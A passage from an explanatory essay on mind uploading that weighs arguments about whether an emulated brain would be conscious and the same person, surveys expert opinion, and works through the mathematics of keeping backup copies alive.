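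It is also unclear how much of the brain an isomorph would have to copy. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that functional similarity is a matter of degree, and suggests that a complex, integrated function such as consciousness may depend on fine details. An upload without neuropeptides or long-term plasticity might closely resemble the original and still not be an isomorph. The argument gives no reason to think that a digital twin trained on someone's letters would be conscious, since the twin is only a simulation.

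The argument must also extend from chips to software. A chip that replaces one neuron is a physical object that acts on its neighbours. In an ordinary computer, the same processor updates many simulated neurons in turn, and between updates each neuron is only a set of numbers in memory. Chalmers tries to connect the two cases by imagining a tiny person in place of each neuron. These people gradually take over each other's work, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until a single clerk does everything. He argues that if the written records preserve the organisation, the experience survives too, although it does not belong to the clerk. A reader who accepted the silicon neurons might reasonably reject this step, since the parts no longer act on each other directly.

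The argument has a smaller gap because the switch experiment doesn't work if the two circuits run at different speeds. Chalmers therefore concedes that a change of speed might alter experience, though he thinks this would be arbitrary. The experiment wouldn't cover an emulation as slow as the largest human-scale model so far.

### Searle's causal powers

Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* describes a person who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in it by following rules for manipulating the characters. The person understands none of the conversation, and Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. In his view, brains produce minds through particular causal powers, and a simulation represents those powers without having them, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. He allowed that an artificial machine could think if it had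 the same causal powers as a brain. But he thought it absurd that, as Chalmers quotes him, "a sequence of water-pipes, or a set of wind-machines" could be conscious just by having the right organisation.

Functionalists reply that some simulations have the property they simulate. Chalmers writes that a simulated computer is a computer, even though a simulated storm isn't wet. *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, an online reply to a more recent sceptic, gives the example of a simulated calculator, which really adds. As for the water pipes, Chalmers points out that if nobody knew that 100 billion neurons could produce experience, the idea would seem just as odd.

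These examples don't show whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like addition. Searle did not identify the causal powers that a computer lacks, so an engineer who accepts his position would not know what to add. Functionalists also need a reason to classify consciousness with addition, and the main one they give is the replacement argument.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT) by starting from features he takes every experience to have, then asking what a physical system would need to have them. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, not on what the system does. Integrated information, written as Φ, measures how far a system's parts act on each other as a unified whole, beyond what they do separately.

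*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) illustrates the idea with three coin-counting devices that do the same job but differ in their causal structure. An even smaller example needs only two devices, each with two switches and a light that comes on when both switches are at 0. In the "loop" device, at every tick of a clock, switch A takes the opposite of B's last value and B copies A's last value:

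A(t+1) = 1 − B(t), B(t+1) = A(t)

In the "chain" device, switch C flips at every tick, and D flips only if C was at 1.

| Tick | Loop (A, B) | Chain (C, D) | Light on both devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | On |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Off |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | Off |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | Off |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | On |

The two devices' lights always match. Each device also steps through four states in a fixed cycle, so their states can be paired one to one and follow the same rule, which meets Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of emulation. But IIT assigns some integration to the loop, because A and B affect each other, and none to the chain as a whole, because C affects D but D never affects C.

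The same reasoning applies to machines that could pass for people. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that a purely feed-forward system, in which signals never loop back, has a Φ of zero yet can implement any input-output function. An ordinary computer contains loops, but its circuits are not arranged like those of the brain it simulates. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) gives a worked example in which a standard computer simulates a small integrated system but has a fundamentally different causal structure. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch drew the same conclusion about a digital simulation of a human brain, even one that includes the biophysics of its neurons and synapses.

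The best-known reply is the "unfolding argument", published in *Consciousness and Cognition* in 2019. If a feed-forward network can give all the same answers as one with loops, any experiment that relies on what subjects say or do will have the same result for both, so it could not show that the loops matter. *On the utility of toy models* argues that researchers should instead judge the theories by how well they explain human consciousness. This would fairly test IIT's account of people, but human brains have both the loops and the functions, so success would not show which of the two an upload needs.

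IIT may allow some uploads to be conscious. Chalmers's definition of functional organisation includes the links between components, so by his definition, too, the loop and the chain have different functional organisations at the level of switches. Hardware with a physical part for each neuron, connected as the neurons were, might be conscious under both theories. The theories differ on whether simulated neurons that share a processor count as parts.

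### Is life necessary?

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) rejects the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness. He argues for a form of biological naturalism, in which consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. One of his examples, from Alex O'Connor's interview page *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, is that some neurons interact with metabolism, the chemistry by which a body obtains and uses energy. A complete simulation of the brain would therefore have to simulate metabolism too. However, a program can model how a cell uses energy without having to keep itself alive.

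Seth's critics ask which feature of life matters and why. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes two kinds of biological naturalism and finds neither entirely compelling. According to one, consciousness requires sophisticated functioning that familiar computers can't achieve because they lack something, such as a metabolism. If that is true of uploads, emulations will keep failing to behave like the animals they copy, and engineers should notice.

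A biological naturalist might instead hold that an upload could function perfectly and still feel nothing, with no malfunction to reveal the absence. A functionalist can respond with the replacement argument. The naturalist would then have to accept that experience fades or explain the fading away, perhaps as Mogensen does.

### Mortal computation

A related argument starts from the fact that software is "immortal" in the sense that it can outlast any one machine. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton proposed the term "mortal computation" for a process so closely bound to the peculiarities of one piece of hardware that it ends when the hardware does. Kleiner's *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) argues that if consciousness is a computation at all, it must be a mortal one and cannot be a program. On this view, an uploaded mind running as software would not be conscious, even if functionalists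 are right that consciousness is a computation.

*Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* (2026) argues that consciousness depends on a specific physical system's dissipative processes, which continually use up energy, and that abstract copying cannot reconstruct them. It adds that even a conscious upload would be someone else, a claim about identity, which is a separate question.

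A functionalist can reply that every brain has its own peculiarities and that a scan is meant to record them. A copy can leave out the remaining physical detail only if that detail is noise that does not affect the mind. Kleiner's own conclusion also has a gap, because he allows that an immortal computation might still *realise* a mortal one, roughly as a program might run a process that is not itself a program. He leaves the question of whether this makes sense to future research.

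### Jaeger's charge of mistaking the map for the territory

In *The Cyborg Myth*, the philosopher and biologist Johannes Jaeger (2026) puts the chance that uploading will ever make anyone immortal at "basically zero". He accuses its supporters of confusing an abstract description of the mind with the mind itself, a mistake that Alfred North Whitehead called the fallacy of misplaced concreteness. Researchers decide what a neuron's "function" is by choosing what to measure and what to ignore. Supporters of uploading then treat this simplified account as everything the neuron contributes.

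Functionalists can agree that a description isn't a mind, and that a connectome stored on a disk is only a description. Their claim is about a running computer, which is a physical machine whose parts cause changes in one another.

Jaeger also attacks the replacement argument. He writes that replacing neurons is unlike replacing planks in a ship, because a cell, unlike a plank, has no fixed job. Cells build and maintain their own parts, and what they do depends on their history and surroundings. Drawing on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, he argues that nobody could list all of a cell's possible behaviours in advance, even in principle, so nobody could know that a chip matched it. He adds that consciousness might be lost at one particular swap, and challenges his opponents to carry out the experiment.

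Jaeger says Chalmers's argument assumes that neurons communicate only through spikes, but Chalmers gave his chips chemical inputs and outputs, and allowed for replacing glial cells too if they matter. The proposed experiment wouldn't settle much, since both sides expect a patient to report no change if the procedure succeeds. Jaeger's point about cells is more serious, but it concerns whether a functional isomorph is possible, which Chalmers assumes. It would matter for uploading if the cell behaviours that nobody can list affect thought and memory. Work on worms and flies could give some indication, because if such behaviours do matter, models with fixed rules would fail to learn and adapt as the animals do.

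### What each conclusion would mean for survival

Doubts about whether computers can be conscious do not show that no upload could be. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes much of the confusion in this field to writers who treat functionalism and computational functionalism as the same view. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, and computational functionalists also hold that the relevant organisation is a computation. Someone can therefore be a functionalist and still deny that running a program is enough for consciousness.

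**No upload could be conscious.** This would defeat the hope of survival, because neither a better scan nor a better machine could help. It would be true if consciousness requires living neurons, but most of the critics discussed here stop short of that requirement. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* describes Seth as open to conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive". Jaeger allows for minds with utterly alien chemistries, but he requires that their hardware and software be inseparable, which rules out living on as a program just as the strictest biological theory does.

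Integrated information theory (IIT) implies that ordinary digital computers could not host a conscious upload. This would mainly change the hardware needed. The scan could still be stored as data, but engineers would have to build it into a machine whose physical connections resembled the brain's. Running it on standard processors, even tens of thousands of them, would produce only a convincing imitation. Backups might still work, because a broken machine could be rebuilt from the stored data. They would not work if consciousness is a mortal computation that no program can realise. Even if engineers could move a mind of that kind into a brain-like machine, it would again have a single body that an accident could destroy.

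**Nobody could know whether an upload was conscious.** A failed upload would look exactly like a successful one, so a company could repeat the same mistake with every customer. This uncertainty wouldn't prevent an upload from being conscious or require different hardware. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that these friends and relatives are conscious. He may be right about what people would believe, but they would believe it just as readily if their friends' experience had faded.

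Experts currently lean towards thinking that uploads could be conscious. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people who work on digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related subjects. The median respondent gave a 90 percent chance that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience, and respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of it. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took digital minds seriously.

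## Would the upload be the same person?

A conscious upload with all of someone's memories might still be a different person, because two people can be exactly alike. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin with the same kind of experiences as him. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. He and the twin are qualitatively identical, meaning they share all their qualities, but not numerically identical, because there are two of them. Chalmers argued that the right functional organisation is enough for consciousness, but the twin example shows that it isn't enough to make someone the same person.

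Another of Chalmers's examples, with a few details added, shows where philosophers disagree. Dave falls asleep in a clinic, and a machine scans his brain without harming it. The next morning a man wakes up in the bed and a conscious upload wakes up in a computer. Chalmers calls them BioDave and DigiDave. Each remembers falling asleep as Dave, and each expects to go home to Dave's house. In a second version, which is ordinary scan-and-copy, the upload is the same but the scan destroys Dave's brain, so only DigiDave wakes up. Nobody knows how to do the harmless scan, but the first version is useful for considering whether an upload could be Dave when someone else has a claim to be him.

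### Two scans and five views

| View | The scan leaves Dave's brain intact | The scan destroys Dave's brain |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | BioDave is Dave | Dave dies |
| Psychological, with a rule against branching | Neither is Dave | DigiDave is Dave |
| Closest continuer | BioDave is Dave | DigiDave is Dave |
| Parfit's | Dave has what matters in survival twice over | Dave has what matters in survival |
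| Branching identity | Both continue Dave, with equal claims | DigiDave continues Dave |

On the biological view, a person survives only if their brain or their whole living body survives. The philosopher Eric Olson defends the whole-body version, arguing that each of us is a human animal. Taveira's student thesis, *From Carbon to Silicon* (2025), opens with a case that separates the two versions. Doctors offer a person dying after a car crash either an upload that will control a new body or a dangerous transplant of their brain into a new body. A patient who thinks survival depends on the brain should choose the transplant, but one who agrees with Olson should expect to die either way, because the injured animal is left behind.

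On the psychological view, Dave survives as whoever has inherited his memories, intentions and character in the right way. An old man may have forgotten his childhood, but he remembers middle age, when he remembered more of his childhood. Philosophers call a chain of such overlaps psychological continuity. If a destructive scan passes on Dave's memories and character in the right way, he survives it.

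The harmless scan is harder for the psychological view, because BioDave and DigiDave are both continuous with Dave. If both were Dave, they would be the same person, even if BioDave had a headache and DigiDave didn't. Supporters can avoid this contradiction by adding a rule that continuity preserves identity only when it doesn't branch. But then Dave doesn't survive the harmless scan, although the man in the bed has his brain, body and memories. If the technicians had never switched on the upload, that man would have been Dave.

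The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a person survives as their closest continuer, the later being most closely related to them, provided that the relation is close enough. On this view, BioDave is Dave if he exists, because he has Dave's brain as well as his memories. If he doesn't exist, DigiDave is Dave. These verdicts probably match most people's first reactions, but they make DigiDave's identity depend on whether someone else exists. If DigiDave heard that the machine might have failed to destroy the brain, he couldn't tell whether he was Dave by examining himself and would have to find out whether anyone had woken up in the bed.

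Preserved brains make the question of identity stranger. Chalmers describes a future in which technicians make several uploads from Dave's preserved brain, using a better scanner each time, before doctors revive the brain itself. On Nozick's view, the first upload might be Dave for decades, and it is hard to say whether he would stop being Dave when the brain was revived.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined surgeons dividing a person's brain and putting each half into a different body, where it works well. The person can't be identical to both resulting people. But if only one half had been transplanted successfully, we would say that the person had survived, and a second success shouldn't turn survival into death. Parfit concluded that the person's relation to each resulting person contains everything worth caring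 about. He called this relation R, and it consists mainly of psychological continuity.

By Parfit's reasoning, the destructive scan is about as good for Dave as ordinary survival, but that reasoning is harder to accept after the harmless scan. Suppose doctors tell BioDave that he has a week to live. DigiDave has all of Dave's memories and personality, and lacks only BioDave's experiences since the scan. On this view, BioDave should regard his own death as little worse than losing a few days' memories. Most people in his position would probably be much more frightened.

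### Chalmers's arguments for and against

Chalmers turns the harmless scan into an argument that destructive uploading is a form of death:

1. If the scan leaves Dave's brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain.
3. So when the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

People would probably let BioDave keep the house and the friends, which suggests they would accept step 1. Step 2 is plausible because DigiDave is the same in both versions, and it seems odd that destroying a brain in another room could make him Dave. Nozick would reject step 2. Chalmers thinks an optimist does better to treat the harmless scan as a division like Parfit's, in which Dave survives as both men without being identical to either, though the optimist must then explain why DigiDave has no right to the house.

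The opposing argument uses a thought experiment about gradual replacement. Each month, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's original brain with silicon circuits that do the same job, until none of it is left after 100 months. Dave₁ is the person after one month, Dave₂ is the person after two, and so on.

1. For every n below 100, Dave₍ₙ₊₁₎ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If that is true, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
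3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

Someone who rejects step 1 must believe that replacing 1 percent of a brain can end a person's existence. Chalmers then makes the replacements smaller, down to a single neuron. Neurons die in everyday life, so if losing one could be fatal, people might be dying without anyone noticing. A critic could reply that survival comes in degrees and that the surgery gradually kills Dave. But the brain replaces its matter over the years, and the critic would have to explain why this doesn't gradually kill everyone.

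Small steps can still add up to a different person. Parfit discussed a series of cases in which more and more of one person's memories give way to another's. No single step seems to matter, yet the people at the two ends share no memories. Dave has a better claim to remain the same person, because his psychology stays the same throughout. But someone who holds the biological view will say that what matters is his living tissue, and none of it is left.

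Chalmers strengthens the argument by keeping Dave conscious during the operation. No single replacement is large enough to interrupt his experience, so he has one stream of consciousness throughout. Chalmers calls such continuity "an extremely strong basis" for saying that a person continues. At most this makes an unbroken stream sufficient for survival, since patients survive general anaesthetics and it therefore can't be necessary.

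Chalmers then imagines speeding up the surgery from months to hours, minutes and seconds. If Dave survives at each of these speeds, it is hard to see why he should die when the surgeons replace everything at once. Instant destructive uploading would then be a form of survival, which contradicts the conclusion about DigiDave. Chalmers accepts that the two arguments can't both be sound. He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the partly replaced brains carry Dave's identity from one stage to the next, and instant uploading has no such stages. Similarly, a ship seems to remain the same ship if its owners replace its planks one by one, while a duplicate built from scratch seems to be a new ship.

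Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive upload. He is "reasonably confident" that a person would survive gradual uploading and says he would be happy to undergo it. He also imagines a future AI building a functional isomorph of Einstein from his writings and other records. A pessimist would consider the result a copy, while an optimist would consider it Einstein himself, waking as if from a long coma.

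### Does it help to go slowly?

Wiley and Koene (2016) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that it is a mistake to believe, as many people do, that gradual replacement would save the patient but even a perfect scan-and-copy would produce "just a copy". To keep the comparison fair, they assume that both methods produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They then imagine an intermediate procedure in which billions of tiny devices settle beside the neurons, learn what each neuron does, and all take over at the same instant when a master switch is flipped.

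Wiley and Koene first compare this instant replacement with scan-and-copy. Both move the brain's functions to a new place, although instant replacement may seem safer because the new brain appears to be where the old one was. A device can't occupy the same space as the neuron it replaces, so each neuron's function moves 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres. They ask why a person should survive that move but not one across a room. Any maximum distance would be arbitrary. It would be just as odd if a new brain contained more of Dave when it was closer to the old one, because the new brain would be exactly the same at any distance.

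Wiley and Koene add that the tiny jumps total hundreds or thousands of kilometres over a whole brain. The sum is right, since 86 billion jumps of 50 thousandths of a millimetre make 4,300 kilometres. But it proves little because nothing moves that far, just as nobody walks a kilometre when a thousand people each take a one-metre step.

Wiley and Koene next compare instant replacement with slow replacement, which would still be fast. Finishing in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and finishing in a day would mean replacing a million. Even Dave's 100 months would require about 330 a second. They argue that no particular speed could determine whether the person survives when the finished brains are identical. No measurement could reveal an effect of speed on identity, so the simpler theory leaves it out. They conclude that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy either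 both preserve the person or both fail, and they favour the first answer.

The argument works well against anyone who prefers slow replacement only because it feels safer. It excludes practical differences by design, but these could matter to a patient. Surgeons who replaced a brain slowly might be able to stop if something went wrong.

The argument's weakness is its assumption that two brains with the same structure must have the same claim to be Dave. An atom-for-atom forgery of a painting isn't the original, because of where it came from. How each artificial brain came to exist might matter for Dave too. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends gradual uploading in particular by appealing to immanent causation, roughly the way a thing's earlier states cause its later ones. During gradual replacement, each new part joins a working brain and helps to produce its next state. In scan-and-copy,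 the brain stops, and technicians store a description of it and use the description to build something else.

Wiley and Koene compare scan-and-copy with instant replacement mainly by distance, which overlooks another difference that may matter. Scan-and-copy works from a stored description of the brain, while in instant replacement each device takes over directly from a neuron. Someone could therefore accept instant replacement and still reject scan-and-copy, but they would have to explain why a direct handover preserves a person and a recorded one doesn't. A pause in brain activity can't be the whole explanation, since surgical patients survive deep cooling that stops it, though they keep the same brain throughout.

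### Can a person move, or divide?

Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi object that an upload would require a person to move in a way that seems impossible. In a 2012 passage that Wiley and Koene quote, they consider the idea that a person is a substratum, an underlying thing that has mental properties, not just a collection of them. In an instant upload, that thing would have to jump from the brain to the computer without crossing the space between. Schneider and Corabi are pessimistic about gradual replacement too, because they think it raises exactly the same problems. They therefore agree that the two methods would succeed or fail together, but they expect both to fail.

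Wiley and Koene reply that minds have no location and so don't need to move. A brain realises a mind roughly as a printed copy realises a novel. Publishers can print thousands of copies, but there is only one novel, and it survives as long as one copy does.

Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract in the way a novel is, so that one person could exist in many instances, as a book has many copies. He adds that the leading theories of personal identity are incompatible with this view because they treat a mind as a particular concrete thing, and that Chalmers's defence of uploading fails for the same reason. The view is hard to accept, because a novel doesn't feel pain and burning one copy doesn't harm it. If Dave were like a novel, killing BioDave, the biological original, after the scan would leave Dave unharmed.

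Michael Cerullo, who works with the Carboncopies Foundation and the Brain Preservation Foundation, defends a different answer, branching identity, which holds that a person can split. Wiley and Koene recommend it for uploads that leave the original alive, and describe the results as "multiple descendants of equal primacy". On this view DigiDave, the upload, is as much a continuation of the original person as BioDave, who has the old brain. Parfit's view is the closest comparison, but he concluded that identity isn't what matters, while Cerullo holds that it still does and allows it to divide.

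McKenzie and colleagues explain that, for some supporters of branching identity, each branch becomes a distinct person immediately after the split, so ending one would be a death. They contrast this with Ken Hayworth's view that identity consists mainly of memories, which might make it acceptable to create and delete branches as long as the memories persist. If BioDave had a week to live, Hayworth could say that little would be lost, while Cerullo would have to say that a person was about to die.

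A harmless scan would be a poor way to escape death, even if branching identity is correct. Before the scan, Dave can expect to wake up as DigiDave, the upload, but also as BioDave, the original, who is still mortal. BioDave would need another scan just before he died, and he would have the same doubts about it.

Branching identity also changes what "the same person" means. Two people can each continue Dave, so continuing him isn't the same as being numerically identical to him. The courts would have to decide which of them was still married and who owed Dave's debts. A critic might say that supporters have only renamed the fact that two people remember the same life. Supporters can answer that ordinary survival also consists of one stage of a life leading to another, and that nothing guarantees there will be only one next stage.

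### What people believe

Most philosophers surveyed on this question think or lean towards thinking that uploading is death. The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked, "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 54.23 percent of the 1,016 respondents accepted or leaned towards death, 27.46 percent accepted or leaned towards survival, and 18.80 percent gave other answers. These figures exclude people who skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with the issue.

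The uploading question doesn't specify that the emulation is conscious, so some respondents may have answered "death" because they thought it wouldn't be. The survey also asked about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. This offers a rough check, because the duplicate would have an ordinary brain and few people would doubt that it was conscious. On that question, 40.06 percent chose death and 35.24 percent chose survival. Doubts about digital consciousness may explain part of the 14-point difference in votes for death, but different groups answered the two questions. The uploading question also doesn't specify whether the replacement is gradual.

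Philosophers' theories don't fully predict their answers. In the same survey, 44 percent favoured a psychological view of personal identity, 19 percent a biological view and 15 percent a further-fact view. On a further-fact view, being the same person involves something beyond bodily and psychological facts, such as having the same soul. No scan could show whether that had come along. Chalmers gives figures from the earlier 2009 survey that connect such views to teletransportation:

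| View of personal identity | Teletransportation is survival | Teletransportation is death |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
| Further-fact | 33% | 47% |
| Biological | 12% | 70% |

People who work in brain preservation are much more optimistic. McKenzie and colleagues asked their 22 practitioners what they thought of whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself". They told respondents to imagine a complete emulation done as well as possible, on brain-like hardware if necessary. Thirteen mostly or fully expected it to be revival with continuity of experience, and three leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected it not to be revival.

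This 73 percent majority is weaker evidence than it looks. Practitioners who would never want preservation for themselves were told to imagine how someone they knew who had signed up would answer, so some replies may not reflect the respondent's own opinion. The researchers also acknowledge that they should have made "mostly" and "fully" separate answers. Cerullo also co-authored the survey.

Cryonics customers seem more divided. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of cryonicists thought an emulation of them would be them in the ways that matter. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43 percent of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. This baffled the survey's writer, who wondered whether they would really accept a 1 percent chance of dying now to spare that future person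 the same risk.

The testimony of actual uploads might change these opinions, but it shouldn't settle the question, because each upload would repeat what the original believed, whether or not the original had survived. One practitioner remarked that a faithful emulation of an emulation enthusiast would be enthusiastic too, while that of a sceptic would be troubled by its situation.

### Choosing without knowing the answer

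Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that people can decide against uploading without first settling what it would do to them. He treats the decision as a bet on whether Ray Kurzweil is right to expect computers to have minds, or Searle was right that running a program isn't enough for a mind. If Searle is right, a destructive upload kills the patient and leaves an imitation with no consciousness. Agar concludes that uploading is irrational because nobody can eliminate this risk. His argument concerns consciousness, but the same reasoning could apply to identity, since a conscious upload who is someone else would be no better for the patient than an unconscious one.

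Agar modelled the argument on Pascal's wager, the claim that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Levy, in *Searle's wager* (2011), replies that the principle behind Agar's version is useless as a guide to action, because people could hardly do anything if they had to avoid everything that might kill them. He also thinks the chance that uploading means death is lower than Agar recognises. According to a commentary published by IEET, he remains agnostic about whether uploading would be rational.

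Agar defended his conclusion in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). His case doesn't have to depend on the principle that Levy attacks. As the IEET commentary presents it, the wager rests on the loss if uploading fails being much greater than the gain if it works. People cross roads because the danger is tiny and they have somewhere to go, whereas a healthy person who uploads might be taking a large risk for a small improvement on the life they already have.

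Whether the asymmetry exists depends on how long the person would otherwise live. In the illustrative table below, a successful upload gives someone 1,000 more years, a failed one gives them none, and every year counts equally. An upload succeeds if it is conscious and is the same person, or at least preserves what matters in survival.

| Person | If they decline | If uploading works | If it fails | Chance of success that makes uploading worthwhile |
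|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, can upload later | 40 years, then the same choice | 1,000 years | 0 | None, if waiting is safe |
| Healthy, offered one chance | 40 years | 1,000 years | 0 | Above 4% |
| Dying, with a month left | 1 month | 1,000 years | 0 | Above 0.008% |
| Dead, with a preserved brain | 0 | 1,000 years | 0 | Anything above 0 |

For healthy people, the wager depends on the option to wait. They can live out their remaining 40 years and then take the same gamble, so uploading now only puts those years at risk. If they had a single chance to upload, a 5 percent probability of success would justify taking it, at least for someone who cared only about the expected number of years.

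Waiting carries some risk, because a person might die suddenly and lose the chance to upload. At the current American rate of accidental death, waiting a year would reduce expected life as an upload by at most about half a year. It would add one fairly certain year, so waiting would still be better. But if a successful upload could expect to live 10,000 years, waiting would be better only if the chance of success were below about 19 percent. A longer promised life therefore weakens the argument for delay and makes the decision depend more on a forecast that nobody can check.

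A dying person has almost nothing to lose by uploading. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of Agar's paper similarly noted that old age will annihilate our minds anyway. The participant added that if one side may invoke an undetectable risk that uploading destroys the mind, the other may invent one that *not* uploading destroys it. This is a fair objection to bare possibilities, but serious philosophers defend biological theories of identity with arguments.

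The choice in the last row is harder than it looks. A destructive scan would use up a preserved brain that future doctors might otherwise revive, so someone who holds the biological view would want to wait for revival. Even a successful upload could be worse than death. McKenzie and colleagues warn that an upload might run on a system controlled by someone who didn't have its interests in mind, and note that this should worry people more if they think the upload would be them. A person who wants their brain preserved would have to weigh all this in advance and leave instructions, because they won't be able to decide when the technology arrives.

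## How long could an uploaded person last?

An upload would have no body to age, but the computer running it could burn, flood or wear out. If each machine had a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, a person who existed on only one would have an even chance of lasting 69 years, less than most newborn babies can expect. Backups improve the odds, and Sandberg and Armstrong worked out how many copies a person would need to have some chance of lasting forever.

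### How many copies would be enough?

Sandberg and Armstrong write µ for the chance that a given copy fails in a given period, here a year. They assume that the copies fail independently, and that someone quickly replaces any lost copy from a surviving one. A person with N copies then dies only if all N fail in the same year, which has a probability of µ^N. If µ is 1 percent, the yearly chance of death is 1 in 10,000 with two copies and 1 in a million with three.

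Any fixed number of copies will eventually fail. A person with three copies has a 99.9999 percent chance of surviving each year, but the chance of surviving every year so far falls to half after about 690,000 years and keeps shrinking towards zero. To have any chance of lasting forever, the person must keep adding copies.

If there are N(t) copies in year t, the chance of surviving every year is

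P = (1 − µ^N(1)) × (1 − µ^N(2)) × (1 − µ^N(3)) × …

As long as no single year is certain to be fatal, this product stays above zero when the yearly risks add up to a finite total. Sandberg and Armstrong showed that the number of copies can grow as slowly as the logarithm of time, N(t) = log_a(t). This means adding one copy each time the upload's age multiplies by a. The risk in year t is then

µ^(log_a(t)) = t^(−b), where b = log(1/µ) / log(a)

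The sum 1 + 1/2^b + 1/3^b + … is finite only if b is greater than 1, which requires a to be less than 1/µ. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, 1/µ is 100, so a person has a chance of lasting forever if they add a copy each time their age multiplies by 10, but no chance if they wait for it to multiply by 100.

| Years | Copies | Yearly chance of losing all copies | Chance of losing all copies during these years |
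|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 8.6% |
| 10–99 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100–999 | 3 | 1 in a million | 0.09% |
| 1,000–9,999 | 4 | 1 in 100 million | 0.009% |

If the pattern continues without end, the person has about a 90 percent chance of never losing all their copies. Most of the danger comes in the first nine years, and keeping two copies from the start would raise that chance to about 99 percent. Even in the millionth year, the schedule in the table requires only seven copies.

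Sandberg and Armstrong seem to have made a mistake in calculating how much copying this takes, though it doesn't affect their main result. They give the rate of copying in year n as

R = log_a(n+1) / (µ log_a(n))

which tends towards 1/µ. At a 1 percent risk, that would mean making 100 copies from each existing one every year. The formula would be correct if µ were the share of copies that survive, but in the rest of the paper it is the share destroyed. Dividing by the surviving share, 1 − µ, gives a rate that tends towards 1/(1 − µ), or about 1.01. In the long run, then, the person only has to replace about one copy in every hundred each year.

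The calculation is about the survival of information. Backups save a person only if a restored copy is that person. Someone who thinks a person would survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy should expect little from backups, because a restored backup would also be a copy built from a stored description.

### Dangers that reach every copy

The theorem also assumes that no single event can destroy all the copies. Suppose the risk of such an event is 1 in 10,000 a year. Even with unlimited copies, the person would have only an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years, and a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 100,000. For the person to have any chance of surviving forever, this risk would have to keep falling, fast enough for its yearly values to add up to a finite total. If it halved every century, for example, the total would be about 2 percent, and the person would have a 98 percent chance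 of never being destroyed by such an event.

Some dangers threaten many copies but not all. Sandberg and Armstrong suppose that a fraction r of a person's M backups always share the same fate, perhaps because one company stores them, while the rest fail independently. The yearly chance of losing everything is then µ^(1 + (1 − r)M), because the linked copies count as one. If 18 out of 20 backups share a fate, the person is no safer than with three independent copies.

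A software fault could affect every copy at once. The system that manages the backups might fail to notice a lost copy, or overwrite good copies with a damaged one. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest using several independent management systems, with a higher-level system to replace any that fail. They acknowledge that this design could have its own faults, and that beyond a certain point extra copies bring no further benefit.

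Running the copies on different software would protect them from a shared bug that could make them all fail at once, but two programs might not run the same mind in quite the same way. If one had slightly different learning rules, its copy could gradually develop a different personality.

Stored data can also develop errors that go unnoticed, which engineers call latent faults. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* draws on earlier research into these faults in disk arrays. Suppose a person has two backups, each with a 1 percent chance per year of developing a latent fault. If nobody checks them for 50 years, the chance that both will be unusable by the end is 16 percent. If someone checks and repairs them every year, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.5 percent over the same period.

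Checking a running upload is harder than checking a stored file. A file should stay the same, so software can compare it with a known good copy, but an upload's synapses are supposed to change as it learns. An error might look like a new memory or a change of mood. Operators could run two copies with the same inputs and look for differences, but this would double the computing needed. They could also keep old backups, although restoring one from ten years ago would erase everything the person had learned and experienced since.

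A perfectly preserved backup is useless if no machine can read it. Someone who stored family photos on Zip disks in 1995, along with a drive to read them, would struggle to connect that drive to a modern computer. An upload would need its emulation software as well as its data, so operators would have to move both to new systems repeatedly. If they did this every ten years, and each move had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining all the copies, the moves alone would create a common-mode risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year.

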